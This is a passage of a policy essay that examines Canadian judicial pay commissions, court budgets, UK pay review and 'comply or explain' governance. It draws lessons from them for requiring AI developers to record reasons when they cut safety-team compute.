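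Jean-Michel Boudreau, the association's lawyer, says the government's response is silent on this evidence (Schmitz 2025, *Federal judges ‘reluctantly’ take Carney gov’t to court in dispute over pay*). This is a slight exaggeration, because the government acknowledges the new data and the growing gap in a single sentence and doesn't dispute either. It then returns to the DM-3 comparison without explaining why a gap of this size should count for so little. This is the weakest part of the response, because the 2005 judgment requires such an explanation.

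Ottawa also argued that indexing already gives judges a real raise in most years. The judges reply that if indexing is always enough, the commission is redundant. The government's claim was narrower, because it depended on salary levels in 2025. But the government also dismissed as irrelevant the commission's point that judges had received nothing beyond indexing since 2004. A commission that could never consider this would find it hard to recommend a raise beyond indexing after a long period without one.

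A developer would have a similar choice of measures. If it doubled the compute for safety research while its total compute tripled, it could truthfully report a doubling while critics correctly pointed out that safety's share had fallen by a third. The commission would need to settle on a measure before such a dispute began.

### Whether good lawyers were applying

The commission thought low pay was keeping outstanding candidates away. It pointed to a rise in judicial vacancies between late 2021 and early 2024. It also gave considerable weight to two chief justices, who said highly qualified lawyers in private practice had told them the salary was a deterrent.

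The government disputed both kinds of evidence. The 2021 election had delayed appointments, and Ottawa had funded more than 100 new judgeships, most of which immediately counted as vacancies. By the start of 2025, vacancies were well below their historical average. Official figures showed no shortage of applicants whom the independent screening committees had rated suitable, and the share of appointees from private practice had recently risen. The government said it didn't doubt the chief justices' honesty, but they would benefit from the raise themselves and had not named the lawyers they had spoken to.

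The judges complain that Ottawa repeated arguments the commission had rejected. To some extent it did, but it also replied to the report paragraph by paragraph and offered explanations for the vacancies that it said the commission had failed to consider. This looks like the kind of reweighing the Supreme Court allowed in 2005.

The government may still have been wrong about recruitment. Schmitz found that lawyers' applications for federal judgeships fell from 410 in 2022–23 to 379 the next year and 269 in the year to October 2025. The government could answer that 269 applicants are enough when there are few vacancies. The figures don't show how many of the best lawyers never applied, which was the commission's concern. A court applying the Bodner test doesn't have to determine this.

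A commission on safety budgets would often have to rely on evidence like the chief justices'. A safety team's own members and managers know best whether it has enough chips, but they have an interest in the answer, and outside statistics are much scarcer than they are for judges.

### The associate judges

Associate judges earn 80 percent of a full judge's salary, and the commission recommended raising that to 95 percent. It cited the difficulty of recruiting them, the salaries of their provincial counterparts and their growing responsibilities, which now include trials in cases worth up to $100,000.

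The government replied that no province pays its associate judges as much as 95 percent of a superior court judge's salary. Provinces pay between 62.5 percent, in Quebec, and 90.7 percent, in British Columbia. Several associate judges had become full judges, which the commission had taken as a sign that associate judges leave for better pay, but the government took it as a sign that the job attracts excellent people.

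The government's replies on recruitment and provincial salaries are reasonable, but it barely addressed the added responsibilities. It listed them among the commission's reasons and then described the post as a "junior judicial office" concerned mainly with managing cases. A court could accept the rest of the response and still find this part inadequate.

### Who can hear the judges' case

The raise would benefit every judge of the Federal Court and every judge who might hear an appeal. *In their court battle over pay raises, judges and Ottawa disagree* (Nardi, 2026) describes the months of argument that followed. The association thought it might be quicker and cheaper to go directly to the Supreme Court, so in December 2025 it asked the minister of justice to refer the case there, but the minister declined.

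In March 2026, the government's lawyer suggested that the Federal Court bring in a judge who had retired before April 2024, when the raise would have started. The association objected that the government was indirectly accusing the court's judges of bias and should have formally applied for them to step aside. Boudreau added that the suggestion would solve nothing in the long run, because the three judges of an appeal panel and the nine of the Supreme Court would have the same conflict.

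The court appointed Alexandra Hoy, who had retired from Ontario's Court of Appeal on 1 October 2023. The association said it had no objection to her.

Adam Dodek, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the judges should drop the case. In HR Reporter's *'Judges determining the salaries of judges'* (2026), he calls it a "huge strategic error" that will reduce public confidence in the courts at a time when they have few defenders. Rhéal Fortin, a Bloc Québécois member of Parliament, objected that the judges were acting as both judge and party. His party wants the House of Commons to settle the question. Colin McKinnon, who was a judge for 23 years, called the government's response reasonable and told Schmitz that a challenge by people earning over $400,000 "would not pass the smell test".

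The judges can partly answer Dodek's criticism. Hoy can't award them a raise, and the association hasn't asked her to. If the association wins, the decision goes back to the government. The associate judges have also asked the court to keep control of the case until the government has complied. Dodek's criticism still has force, because the process exists to maintain public confidence, and people who see judges suing for more money may not check what they have asked the court to do.

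Dodek also made a more fundamental criticism, telling Schmitz that the 1997 ruling had put judges and governments in a "constitutional straitjacket". The ruling was supposed to end their conflict over pay, but in his view it has kept them in an adversarial process "with no way out".

Judges disagree about how to resolve these disputes. The Canadian Judicial Council, whose members are the country's 44 chief and associate chief justices, argued for the raise alongside the association but did not join the lawsuit. It wants to negotiate a binding process with the government instead. That would keep most cases like this one out of court, but it would also remove the government's final say over the spending, which the Supreme Court chose to protect in 1997.

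A developer could avoid some of this trouble by choosing a reviewer whose own pay and computing power don't depend on the result, which Canada can't easily do at every level of its courts. A safety team asking for chips would also look less self-interested than a judge asking for a raise, although the same budget pays its members' salaries. A rule for developers would not be part of a constitution, so whoever wrote it could change it if it worked badly.

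### What the dispute has cost so far

The day before the hearing was due to start, *Federal judges' legal tab so far tops $1M* (Schmitz, 2026) reported that Ottawa had accepted as reasonable more than $1 million in legal fees and expenses, which the judges had incurred in the commission's inquiry, before the lawsuit. Since the government pays two thirds of such costs for most judges, its share would be roughly $670,000 or more, on top of the cost of its own lawyers and the commission. This is a small amount for a government deciding on $321 million, but it would be a heavy burden for a small safety team if the developer did not pay.

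The Federal Court set the hearing for 9 and 10 September 2026 in Ottawa, *321 millions $* reports (Vernier, 2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published judgment and no press report confirming that the hearing took place. Fourteen months passed between the commission's report and the hearing date. In the meantime, indexing has raised a judge's salary to $429,000, which is more than the $424,700 the commission recommended from April 2024, although judges would be earning even more if they had also received the raise.

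### How ministers in the UK depart from pay advice

In the UK, the Senior Salaries Review Body, an independent committee, advises ministers every year on the pay of judges, senior civil servants and senior military officers. In 2025, it recommended a 4.75 percent rise for judges, and ministers gave them 4 percent. In 2026, it recommended 3.8 percent, and they gave 3.5 percent. Ministers gave brief reasons both times. The two decisions together left judges' salaries about 1 percent lower than the committee had advised.

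British courts have not made such a committee a constitutional requirement, and they have no equivalent of the Bodner test. A judge who objected to a reduced rise could apply for judicial review, as anyone affected by a government decision can, but would have to show that the minister had acted unlawfully, unfairly or irrationally. A brief explanation that the full rise was unaffordable would probably defeat the claim. In 2018, younger judges won a case in the Court of Appeal over changes to their pensions, but they relied on the law against age discrimination.

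British judges received most of what their committee recommended, even though they have no special right to test the government's reasons. Canada's federal judges have that right and received none of the $28,000 raise. The comparison is a little unfair to Canada, because the British figures cover the whole annual rise, while the Canadian raise would have come on top of indexing. In 2025, indexing alone gave Canadian judges 4.6 percent, more than British judges got in total. Two years of decisions are also too few to show that British ministers would stay close to the committee's advice if it became expensive.

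The UK relies more on a legal floor. By statute, ministers can raise the salaries of senior judges but can't reduce them, so a cut like those in Canada in the 1990s would need an act of Parliament. The floor is simple to enforce because anyone can compare this year's salary with last year's. But it protects only the amount in pounds, so inflation can still reduce what the salary buys.

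## What a recorded reason adds

British ministers explained their departures from pay advice briefly and stayed within a percentage point of it. The Canadian government answered its commission at length in 2025 and refused the whole raise. Evidently a written reason doesn't keep a government close to the advice it receives, but it could have five narrower effects:

1. It fixes the ground for a departure before anyone knows how things will turn out.
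2. It rules out grounds that nobody would put in writing.
3. It states facts that other people can check.
4. It lets people compare later decisions with earlier ones.
5. It makes a departure cost effort and reputation.

### Fixing the ground before the outcome is known

Suppose a developer takes two thousand chips away from a safety test in March to serve a new customer. By September, its managers know whether the customer stayed and whether the untested model caused any trouble. If they can wait until then to explain the cut, they can pick whichever explanation looks best in hindsight. If the model has caused no trouble, for example, they can claim they had judged the test unnecessary. Recording the reason in March prevents this, because the managers don't yet know how the decision will turn out.

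Canadian courts enforce this by refusing to hear reasons that a government left out of its response. American courts apply a similar rule to federal agencies. The rule is named after *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1943 US Supreme Court case. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had stopped a utility company's managers from exchanging shares they bought during its reorganization for shares in the new company. It based the order on what it took to be established court-made rules about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rules didn't support the order. The agency's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganizations did, but the court wouldn't uphold the order on a ground the agency itself hadn't relied on.

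The Chenery rule allows an agency to reconsider and reach the same result, but the agency must adopt the new reason as its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission reconsidered, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

In 2012, a Canadian court went further and set aside British Columbia's refusal to give its provincial judges a raise. In 2010, a commission had recommended freezing their pay for two years, then raising it in 2013 to make up for three years of inflation. The province refused the raise, mainly because of its "net zero" policy, which required savings elsewhere to cover any improvement in public-sector pay. The judge ruled against the province because it had kept repeating this policy instead of answering the commission. The province reconsidered in 2013 and again refused the full raise, this time citing finances that had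 turned out worse than the commission forecast. It also argued that the commission wanted to narrow the gap with better-paid judges to help recruitment, even though the commission had found no recruitment problem.

In *Provincial Court Judges’ Association of British Columbia v. British Columbia (Attorney General)* (2015), two of the three judges on the Court of Appeal for British Columbia held that the province could use neither argument and had to reconsider the report on the facts it had in 2011. Justice Chiasson pointed out that the province's finances had since improved, so the Provincial Court judges could just as well ask the court to consider the figures for 2015, and the process would never end. Without the two arguments, he saw no basis for the refusal and declared the Provincial Court judges entitled to what the commission had recommended, a remedy courts normally avoid. Justice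 Harris, dissenting, agreed that the province shouldn't have used the later figures, but he didn't think its reasons were new, and he thought the declaration encroached on the legislature's control of public money.

The stricter Canadian version would suit a developer better than the Chenery rule, because the developer's managers would nearly always have newer facts to cite by the time a reviewer sent a decision back. It would also need to allow for real changes in circumstances. One solution is to treat such a change as grounds for a new departure that applies only from the day the company records it, so that a cut made in March would still be judged on the reason given in March.

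### Grounds nobody would put in writing

No government would write that it was holding down judges' pay because they had ruled against it, just as no developer would write that it was shrinking a test team because the team's last report had delayed a launch. If managers have no other ground for a cut, having to publish their reason may stop them from making it.

Governments that reject a recommendation for a reason they would rather not state usually have a more presentable reason as well. Nova Scotia's government gave its judges no raise for two years and 1 percent in the third, although a commission had recommended about 8.9 percent over the same period. In its public reasons, quoted in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Supreme Court Reports* (2020), the government compared the judges with prosecutors, doctors and others on the public payroll. In a confidential report, the attorney general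 warned the cabinet of criticism if it accepted the recommendations, and also raised the possible effect on current negotiations with unions.

Nobody outside the cabinet knows how much weight ministers gave to these concerns. The duty to give reasons kept the political grounds out of the published response, but those grounds may still have influenced the decision. Such a duty is therefore most useful against a cut that has no respectable justification, and developers short of chips will usually have one.

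### Facts that someone can check

In one of the cases the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2005, New Brunswick gave a checkable reason for its position: the raise its commission recommended for judges was excessive. Judges' pay had already risen 49 percent between 1990 and 2000, and the first year of the recommended raise would have brought the total to 68 percent. Senior civil servants had received 19 percent over the decade. Four witnesses, including an actuary, gave sworn statements showing how the province had calculated its figures, and the court admitted the statements as permitted detail. The province also objected that the commission had misunderstood its job, but the court dismissed that objection as illegitimate.

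The province won, so giving figures doesn't necessarily make it harder to depart from a recommendation. Figures make it easier to tell a sound departure from a weak one, which helps a government or company with a good case. The judges could have shown that 49 percent was wrong or that civil servants were a poor comparison, but they couldn't have tested a statement that current pay was "adequate" in the same way.

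Nobody can test a developer's claim that its safety team "has sufficient compute". The developer could instead write that the team used only 40 percent of its reserved chip-hours last quarter, which anyone with the usage logs could check. The team could then reply that it had been waiting for a model to finish training. But those logs are private, whereas New Brunswick's judges could look up much of the evidence in public statistics. A factual reason is therefore worth little at a developer unless the reviewer can see the records behind it.

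### Comparing one departure with the next

A developer might write in March that it needs the safety team's chips for a single launch and will return them by June. If it writes the same thing in September, a reviewer can see that the exception is becoming the normal budget. An earlier reason can also count against a company when circumstances improve. Managers who cut the safety budget because revenue had fallen will find it awkward to keep the cut once revenue has recovered.

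British Columbia has the clearest record of repeatedly departing from its commissions' advice. In *Provincial Court Judges’ Compensation Case Affirms Importance of Judicial Independence*, Alison Latimer, one of the judges' lawyers, counts four successful court challenges by 2020 to the province's "almost routine" rejection of that advice. The province later had the fourth ruling overturned on appeal. It kept departing from the advice after losing in court, which suggests that comparison alone doesn't change behaviour.

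A record of past reasons can still help someone challenge the latest one. The Supreme Court of Canada accepts that a pattern in a government's earlier responses could justify examining its confidential papers, although the single old ruling that British Columbia's judges cited was not enough. Salary commissions report only every three or four years, and governments change in between. A developer might record several departures in one year under the same managers, making a pattern easier to see and harder to dismiss as old.

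### What a departure costs

A simple model shows when having to give a reason would stop a cut. The numbers are invented for illustration. Managers gain G from the cut. Preparing the reason costs them c. A reviewer rejects the reason with probability p, and a rejection costs the company L. The cut is then worth making only if

G > c + pL.

Suppose that G is 10, c is 1 and L is 40. If the reviewer rejects one reason in ten, the expected cost of the cut is 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5, and the managers go ahead. If the reviewer rejects three in ten, the expected cost is 13, and they don't. The expected cost equals G when p is 9/40, or 22.5 percent. The table adds three variations, all with G at 10.

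| Situation | c | p | L | Expected cost | Cut goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer seldom rejects | 1 | 0.1 | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| Reviewer often rejects | 1 | 0.3 | 40 | 13 | No |
| Company pays for better drafting | 4 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Rejection only means rewriting | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| No reviewer | 1 | 0 | – | 1, plus any loss of reputation | Probably |

If the company spends an extra 3 on better drafting, its lawyers reduce the chance that its reason fails from three in ten to one in ten, which makes the cut worthwhile again. The next row is close to the usual Canadian remedy, in which a court sends the decision back. If a company risks nothing worse than that, even a reviewer who rejects nine reasons in ten will not stop the cut. L is large only if the company loses something it values, for example by having to return the chips with interest or hold back the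 model until the safety team has finished its test.

Whether a penalty deters a cut also depends on how much managers expect to gain. With L at 40, the largest possible loss from a cut is 41, so managers who expect to gain 50 will make it even if they are certain to lose the review. A penalty that deters a small diversion of chips could be trivial compared with the gain from a major product launch, which suggests tying the penalty to the amount of compute the company took.

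The model also shows why p should depend on the quality of the reason. If a sound reason fails one time in twenty and a weak one three times in ten, the expected costs are 3 and 13. A manager who gains 10 from a cut will then make the justified cut but not the unjustified one, which is the purpose of the rule. If the reviewer rejects both at the same rate, managers have no incentive to write a good reason. Real managers would have to guess p and L, some of them badly, but they would face the same trade-off.

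### Companies that must comply or explain

For decades, hundreds of British companies have been subject to a rule with no official reviewer. In 1992, after several corporate scandals, a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury proposed a voluntary code on how companies should run their boards. Board Agenda's *Governance rethink enforced compliance* (2018) traces the rule, known as "comply or explain", to the committee's report. When a company listed on the London stock exchange departs from the code, its shareholders decide whether the explanation is good enough. They can vote against the directors or sell their shares, but they can't send a decision back.

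Most companies comply. Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, quotes the chairman of the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the code, as saying that 94 percent met all its provisions, or all but one or two, in 2014. He argued that letting companies depart from the code had allowed more demanding standards than strict rules would. In the same speech, he announced that the regulator would look more closely at companies' explanations. In the Financial Reporting Council's *Comply or Explain*, a collection for the code's twentieth anniversary, the London Stock Exchange Group similarly argues for flexibility, although it has an interest in flexible rules because it wants companies to list in London.

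The most detailed evidence on the explanations is older. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) followed 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. It checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions of the code, such as having a majority of independent outside directors and limiting executives' notice periods to a year. The companies complied in 84.7 percent of the 10,288 resulting cases. Compliance rose from 76.7 percent in the first year to 91.4 percent in the last.

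Companies that departed from a provision gave no explanation 17 percent of the time, although the code required one. The researchers divided the explanations that companies did give into specific ones, which contained verifiable facts about the company, and general ones. For most provisions, about two departures in ten came with a specific explanation and six with a general one. The news agency Reuters gave a general explanation in 1999, when it said it had no senior independent director because its board considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". The drug company GlaxoSmithKline gave a specific one in 2002, when it said it gave executives two years' notice partly to protect its intellectual property, since their contracts also restricted them from working for competitors.

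The researchers didn't ask whether a specific explanation made business sense, so their count of good explanations is generous. Where they could check the facts, they found that some were wrong. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the version published five years later, again reports that companies often used standard explanations.

These results support the objection that a duty to give reasons produces stock phrases, and they suggest why. Companies rarely improved a poor explanation. They typically repeated it every year until they switched to full compliance. The researchers took this as a sign that shareholders were pressing for compliance and paying little attention to reasons. In the model's terms, p hardly depended on what a company wrote, so the company had little incentive to write a better explanation.

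Shareholders also tended to act late. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and explained this poorly or not at all. Investors apparently put up with this while the business did well. They demanded outside directors only after the company bought a rival in 2004 and issued a series of profit warnings. A safety budget needs a reviewer who acts sooner, because the first clear sign that the budget is too small might be an accident.

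The explanations did contain useful information. A portfolio of companies that either complied or gave specific explanations returned about 5 percent a year more than a portfolio of those that departed with a general explanation or none. The gap exceeded 12 percent after an adjustment for company size and valuation. Companies that departed for specific reasons did about as well as those that complied. The figures suggest that a vague reason can be a warning sign, but they don't show that giving a good reason improves a business. Better-run companies may write better explanations, and the adjustment left out momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

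For three provisions, companies left departures unexplained more often than they gave a specific reason. The researchers thought the freedom to depart was least useful for these provisions, and suggested making two of them compulsory, since nearly every company already met them. The same test could help decide whether a safety budget should have a fixed quota. If developers almost never gave a specific reason for going below a certain level, they would lose little by having to meet it.

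Shareholders may be even less attentive now. In *From principles to prosperity*, published by the Institute of Directors, a former supporter of "comply or explain" from the investment industry says it is past its "sell-by date". Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't study each one's explanations. Companies risk criticism if they depart from any of the 41 provisions in the 2024 code, so they have little reason to try. The article proposes that companies instead explain how they have applied the code's broader principles.

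A developer's safety team might be happy with this result, since a company that follows the commission to avoid criticism has still protected the budget. But appointing another outside director costs a large company very little, while a developer that follows a recommendation on compute may have to turn away customers. The British compliance rates therefore probably overstate what criticism alone would achieve at an AI developer. The finding about vague explanations is more likely to apply there.

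### Experiments on having to justify a decision

Psychologists who study how accountability affects reasoning typically tell some participants that they will have to justify a judgment to another person and tell the rest that their answers are confidential. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most likely to be careful and self-critical if they learn that they will have to justify themselves before they have formed an opinion, and if they don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how they reached the decision, and entitled to ask.

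Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested two of these conditions in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability* (1989) by asking people for their views on controversial political issues. Participants who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated opinions towards their audience's. Those who didn't know thought in more complex ways and considered more than one side. Participants who had already committed to an opinion before learning they would have to justify it mostly looked for ways to defend it.

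British companies behave much like the people who knew their audience. They know that shareholders want compliance, so they comply. A reviewer of safety budgets could avoid this by judging only the managers' reason and not saying how many chips the safety team should have. The managers would still know the commission's view from its recommendation, but they couldn't satisfy the reviewer by guessing what number the reviewer wanted.

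Accountability can also make judgment worse. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they tried to consider everything. A long response to a commission may therefore be no better reasoned than a short one.

In a later study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others. Those accountable for accuracy outperformed those accountable only for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time, although the reasoning-only group shared more useful knowledge. A developer's reason should therefore include a prediction that the reviewer can later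 check against what happened, such as that moving the chips will delay a safety test by no more than two weeks.

Participants in these studies had little at stake, and none had to choose between a safety test and a contract worth millions. Many in the earlier studies were students. The experiments are therefore better evidence about when and to whom managers should explain their decisions than about how many cuts the duty would prevent.

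### Reasons invented to fit

Managers could decide on a cut for commercial reasons and then ask the legal department to write an acceptable justification. The experiments suggest this will be common if managers have to explain a cut only after deciding on it, because people who have already committed to a decision look for ways to defend it. Requiring managers to write and sign the reason themselves before they move any chips would help, though a determined manager could still decide first and then write a reason to fit.

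An invented reason still has to fit the facts, however, and some cuts will have no plausible reason that does. It also commits the company to what it has claimed. If managers say that a safety test is redundant because another team has already run it, the reviewer can ask for that team's results. If they blame a temporary shortage of chips, they will need a different explanation for the next cut once the new chips arrive. A specific false reason therefore leaves a company less freedom than giving no reason. A vague one commits it to almost nothing, so a reviewer who accepted stock phrases would let through most invented reasons.

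### When the stated reason is not the real one

A government or company can give a reason that is specific, accurate and legally sound but isn't why it acted. British Columbia's judges suspected the province of this when it gave them a raise of 3.8 percent for 2017–18 instead of the 8.2 percent a commission had recommended. They wanted to see the cabinet paper behind the decision, and pointed out that in an earlier case such a paper had shown what a judge called an "inappropriate emphasis" on keeping judges' pay linked to the rest of the public sector's.

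The Supreme Court of Canada refused them the new paper because they had no sign that it might show a breach of the Bodner test. It required such a sign for two reasons. Ministers must be able to argue freely in private because they have to defend the cabinet's decision in public, even if they disagreed with it. And any judge who inspected the paper would be reading the government's private discussion of the judiciary. Administrative Law Matters supports this caution, arguing that judges who see more documents tend to review a decision more closely, and that review of judges' pay is supposed to be limited.

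In Nova Scotia, where the judges obtained parts of the attorney general's report, the sign came from the government's published reasons. The government called its commission's work "results-oriented and formulaic", accused the commission of usurping the finance minister's authority, and then granted exactly the raise it had proposed at the hearing.

Under this approach, Nova Scotia's government exposed itself by being rude about the commission, and a more tactful government with the same private motives might have kept its papers secret. The court was firmer about deliberate deception. It said that excluding a document would be contrary to the interests of justice if the document tends to show that a government set out to give the public misleading reasons. But someone must first find enough evidence to persuade a judge to look at the document.

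A reviewer can sometimes do without confidential papers. British Columbia's judges continued their case and won the first round later in 2020, when the court objected to the province's bargaining over pay, as Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. Supreme Court quashes province's move to reject proposed increases* reports. Alison Latimer adds that a member of the opposition had misinformed the legislature before it voted, and that the attorney general had not corrected the errors. All of this came from the public record, but the province later had the ruling overturned, so that record proved a weak basis for the judges' case.

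A company has a weaker claim to secrecy than a cabinet, because its managers have no constitutional duty to defend one another's decisions and it can choose a reviewer with no personal stake in the safety budget. But the argument about frankness still applies. If managers expected a reviewer to read all their messages, they might discuss their real reasons only in conversation, or send everything through the company's lawyers to make it legally privileged, as parts of the Nova Scotia report were. A narrower rule would let the reviewer read the paper that managers had in front of them when they approved the cut. The reviewer would read it in private and wouldn't have to show grounds for suspicion. This would work only if the company had to write such a paper for every departure, because otherwise managers could avoid the rule by writing nothing down.

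## Court staff and operating budgets, which the rule does not protect

A Canadian salary commission reports on judges' salaries, pensions and other benefits. It has no say over court clerks, courtrooms or the computer systems that hold the records, although a court can't hear a case without them. A safety budget is more like these operating costs than a judge's salary, because a safety team mostly needs staff and computer chips.

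### What judges control, and what the government controls

The Supreme Court of Canada defined the courts' administrative independence narrowly in *Walter Valente v. Her Majesty the Queen* (19 December 1985). Judges must control which of them hears a case, when the court sits, which cases are on its list and how courtrooms are used, and they must direct the staff who carry out these tasks. Justice Le Dain chose these matters because they "bear directly and immediately on the exercise of the judicial function". He thought more control over money and personnel might be "highly desirable", but the constitution did not require it.

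In 1997, the Supreme Court of Canada applied this definition to three provinces. It ruled that Alberta's minister of justice could not constitutionally choose the days on which the provincial court sat. He also could not have the power to decide, at any time after a judge's appointment, where the judge had to live, because a minister could use it to punish unwelcome rulings. However, the Court ruled that Prince Edward Island's judges had no right to manage their own budget, and that the province could refuse to pay for their lawyers in the case about their own pay.

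Judges can therefore schedule a trial for Monday in a particular courtroom with a particular clerk, but the government decides how many courtrooms and clerks there are. A safety team with the same protection could choose which model to test, when to test it and which of its engineers to use. That would be worth having because managers couldn't take the engineers away halfway through a test, but they could still halve the team's chips the next quarter.

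### The Filmon Fridays

In July 1993, to help reduce its deficit, Manitoba passed a law that let public employers put staff on unpaid leave for up to 15 days a year. The province imposed ten days in 1993 and ten more in 1994, when it chose seven summer Fridays and three days after Christmas. Manitobans called them "Filmon Fridays" after Premier Gary Filmon. The provincial court closed on those days, except for two courtrooms that dealt with people in custody.

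The judges argued that the government had shut their court. The trial judge disagreed, because the government had consulted the chief judge and assured her that it would supply staff if she wanted to keep the court open. The Supreme Court agreed with the judges, relying on the order of events. On 22 March 1994, a prosecutor had a trial moved from 8 July, the first of the Fridays, to September. The government announced the ten days on 24 March, and the chief judge announced the closure, for exactly the same days, on 6 April. Chief Justice Lamer concluded that the government had forced her decision by withdrawing the staff. He added that even a free decision by the chief judge would have been unconstitutional, because closing the court was for the judges to decide together.

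The same check would be useful at an AI developer. A head of safety might sign a document agreeing to give up chips that managers had already promised to a customer. A reviewer who read only the document would think the safety team had consented, but might doubt it after comparing the dates and seeing that the promise came first.

Manitoba defended the closures as a way to save money. Lamer replied that saving money alone can never justify infringing a Charter right. This is stricter than the rule on pay, which allows a cut to reduce a deficit once a commission has reported. Justice La Forest, who dissented on the need for commissions, agreed with the majority about the closures. The court ruled that the unpaid leave could not apply to the provincial court's employees, although the law had already expired. The judges could recover their lost pay, but the Friday closures were three years past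 and could not be undone.

The ruling protects clerks only to the extent that a court can't open without them. It sets no minimum number, so it would probably have helped the judges little if Manitoba had dismissed a tenth of the staff and left the court open with longer queues. Shortages can also close courts without any order to send staff home. According to the Canadian Bar Association's *Canada's next budget should ease pressures on federal courts* (2026), a letter to a parliamentary committee, Newfoundland and Labrador's provincial court had been "effectively closed" in several places since November 2025 for civil, small claims and traffic cases. In April 2026, a murder trial in the province was delayed because there were too few sheriff's officers.

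### The Federal Court's workload in 2026

The Federal Court, where the judges are suing over their refused raise, also hears challenges to the government's immigration decisions. Alan Diner, who became its chief justice in July 2026, described judges and staff "working around the clock", including evenings, weekends and vacations (The Canadian Press, *Federal Court staff work weekends, on vacation to keep up with cases*, 2026). He said this was "not really an acceptable answer" in the long term (Wilson, *600% increase in cases has Federal court staff working weekends, skipping vacations*, 2026).

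The 600 percent in that headline is too high. Diner was speaking of immigration cases, which made up about 86 percent of the court's new matters in the first half of 2026. He also described the increase as "six times the amount of work", which is an increase of 500 percent. Even that fits only if the comparison starts in 2014, when he joined the court. CBA National's *Calling on the feds to close the federal courts funding gap* gives 6,424 immigration cases for 2020, while Global News' *Lawyers unsure if extra funding can reduce massive caseload at Federal Court* (2026) counts proceedings of every kind.

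| What is counted | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration filings since 2014 | 5,000–6,000 | 33,000 (expected) | 5.5–6.6 |
| Immigration filings since 2020 | 6,424 | 33,000 (expected) | 5.1 |
| All new proceedings since 2020 | 7,600 | 31,000 (to 30 September) | 4.1, or 5.4 at the same pace for a full year |

Immigration filings have therefore risen roughly fivefold since 2020. Filings are a rough measure of work, because people who challenge an immigration decision need the court's permission for a hearing and most don't get one. But a judge still has to read each file, and the court has had 44 judges throughout, so immigration filings per judge have risen from about 146 a year to 750.

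The number of registry staff, who process the documents, hasn't kept up either. *Becoming unsustainable* (CTV News, 2026) reports that staff may need up to eight weeks to process immigration documents, though they aim to do it in 48 hours. The court has also cut the standard length of some immigration hearings from 90 minutes to 45. *Federal Court notes 'historic backlog' in update to immigration case guidelines* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June the court doubled the time applicants have to file their main documents to 90 days, and gave "budget restrictions, and insufficient resources" among its reasons.

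### Where the court's money comes from

The Courts Administration Service, a federal agency, runs the offices of the Federal Court and three other courts with money that Parliament votes every year. Its funding fell by 9.6 percent, from $208.7 million to $188.7 million, according to its *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026). Nearly all of the cut came from a programme to modernize court buildings, so it was less severe than it looks for a court with five times the filings.

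The total also doesn't show money moved from buildings to operations. In the 2024–25 financial year, the agency took $4 million from the buildings programme to pay for its regular operations, and it must put the money back in 2028–29. A developer could do something similar by running this quarter's safety tests on chips it had set aside for next year's safety research. Its total safety budget would look the same, but the research would later be short of chips.

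In 2025, Ottawa gave the courts some protection by exempting the agency from a review that required savings of 15 percent across government. The Canadian Bar Association welcomed this but pointed out that "an exemption from cuts is not a funding solution". The federal budget of November 2026 added $58 million for court administration. More than a week later, according to Baxter (2026), in *Lawyers unsure if extra funding can reduce massive caseload at Federal Court*, the court still didn't know how the government would divide the money. *Federal budget fails to throw 'drowning' courts a life ring* (2026), in the association's magazine, CBA National, argues that the federal courts are no further ahead once "last year's cuts" are counted. The reference to cuts is hard to reconcile with the exemption, though the smaller buildings programme may explain part of the discrepancy.

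Most of the pressure on the Federal Court has come from rising demand, some of which the government itself creates. Under a border security law passed in March 2026, many refugee claimants can appeal only to the Federal Court, and more than 2,000 people have already challenged the law's constitutionality. The Bar Association also blames the immigration department for withholding its reasons for some refusals, which led thousands of applicants to sue just to learn why they had been turned down. The government doesn't have to estimate how such decisions will affect the courts before it makes them.

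A developer can overload its safety team in the same way. If it starts releasing a model every month instead of every quarter, the team has three times as many models to test on the same budget. A commission that met only when managers proposed a cut would never hear about the extra work.

### Proposals for a commission on court budgets

The Bar Association wants the government to consider creating a standing body, modelled on the federal salary commission, to collect data on the courts' needs and publish recommendations. The government would have to respond formally.

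An older proposal would have given judges more power. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Alternative Models of Court Administration* (2006), which a team of professors prepared, compares seven ways of running a court. In every province at the time, courts were a division of the attorney general's ministry. The report recommends that the government continue to set each court's total budget and that judges decide how to spend it. A chief executive who answers to the chief justice would handle daily business. An independent commission would deal with disputes over the total, and one chapter describes its decisions as binding, which Lamer had not required even for judges' pay.

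Supporters of such a commission can point out that a government that cannot threaten judges' pay can still threaten the rest of the court's budget. Canadian Lawyer's *CBA rebukes Alberta premier's push to reform judicial appointment process* reports that in February 2026 Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, demanded a larger role in choosing the province's superior court judges and threatened to withhold funding. That month Richard Wagner, the chief justice of Canada, warned lawyers about "threats to withhold funding for the justice system", though he didn't name her. In CBA National's *Well-funded courts key to judicial independence*, he argues that an independent judiciary depends on equipped courtrooms, trained clerks and security staff.

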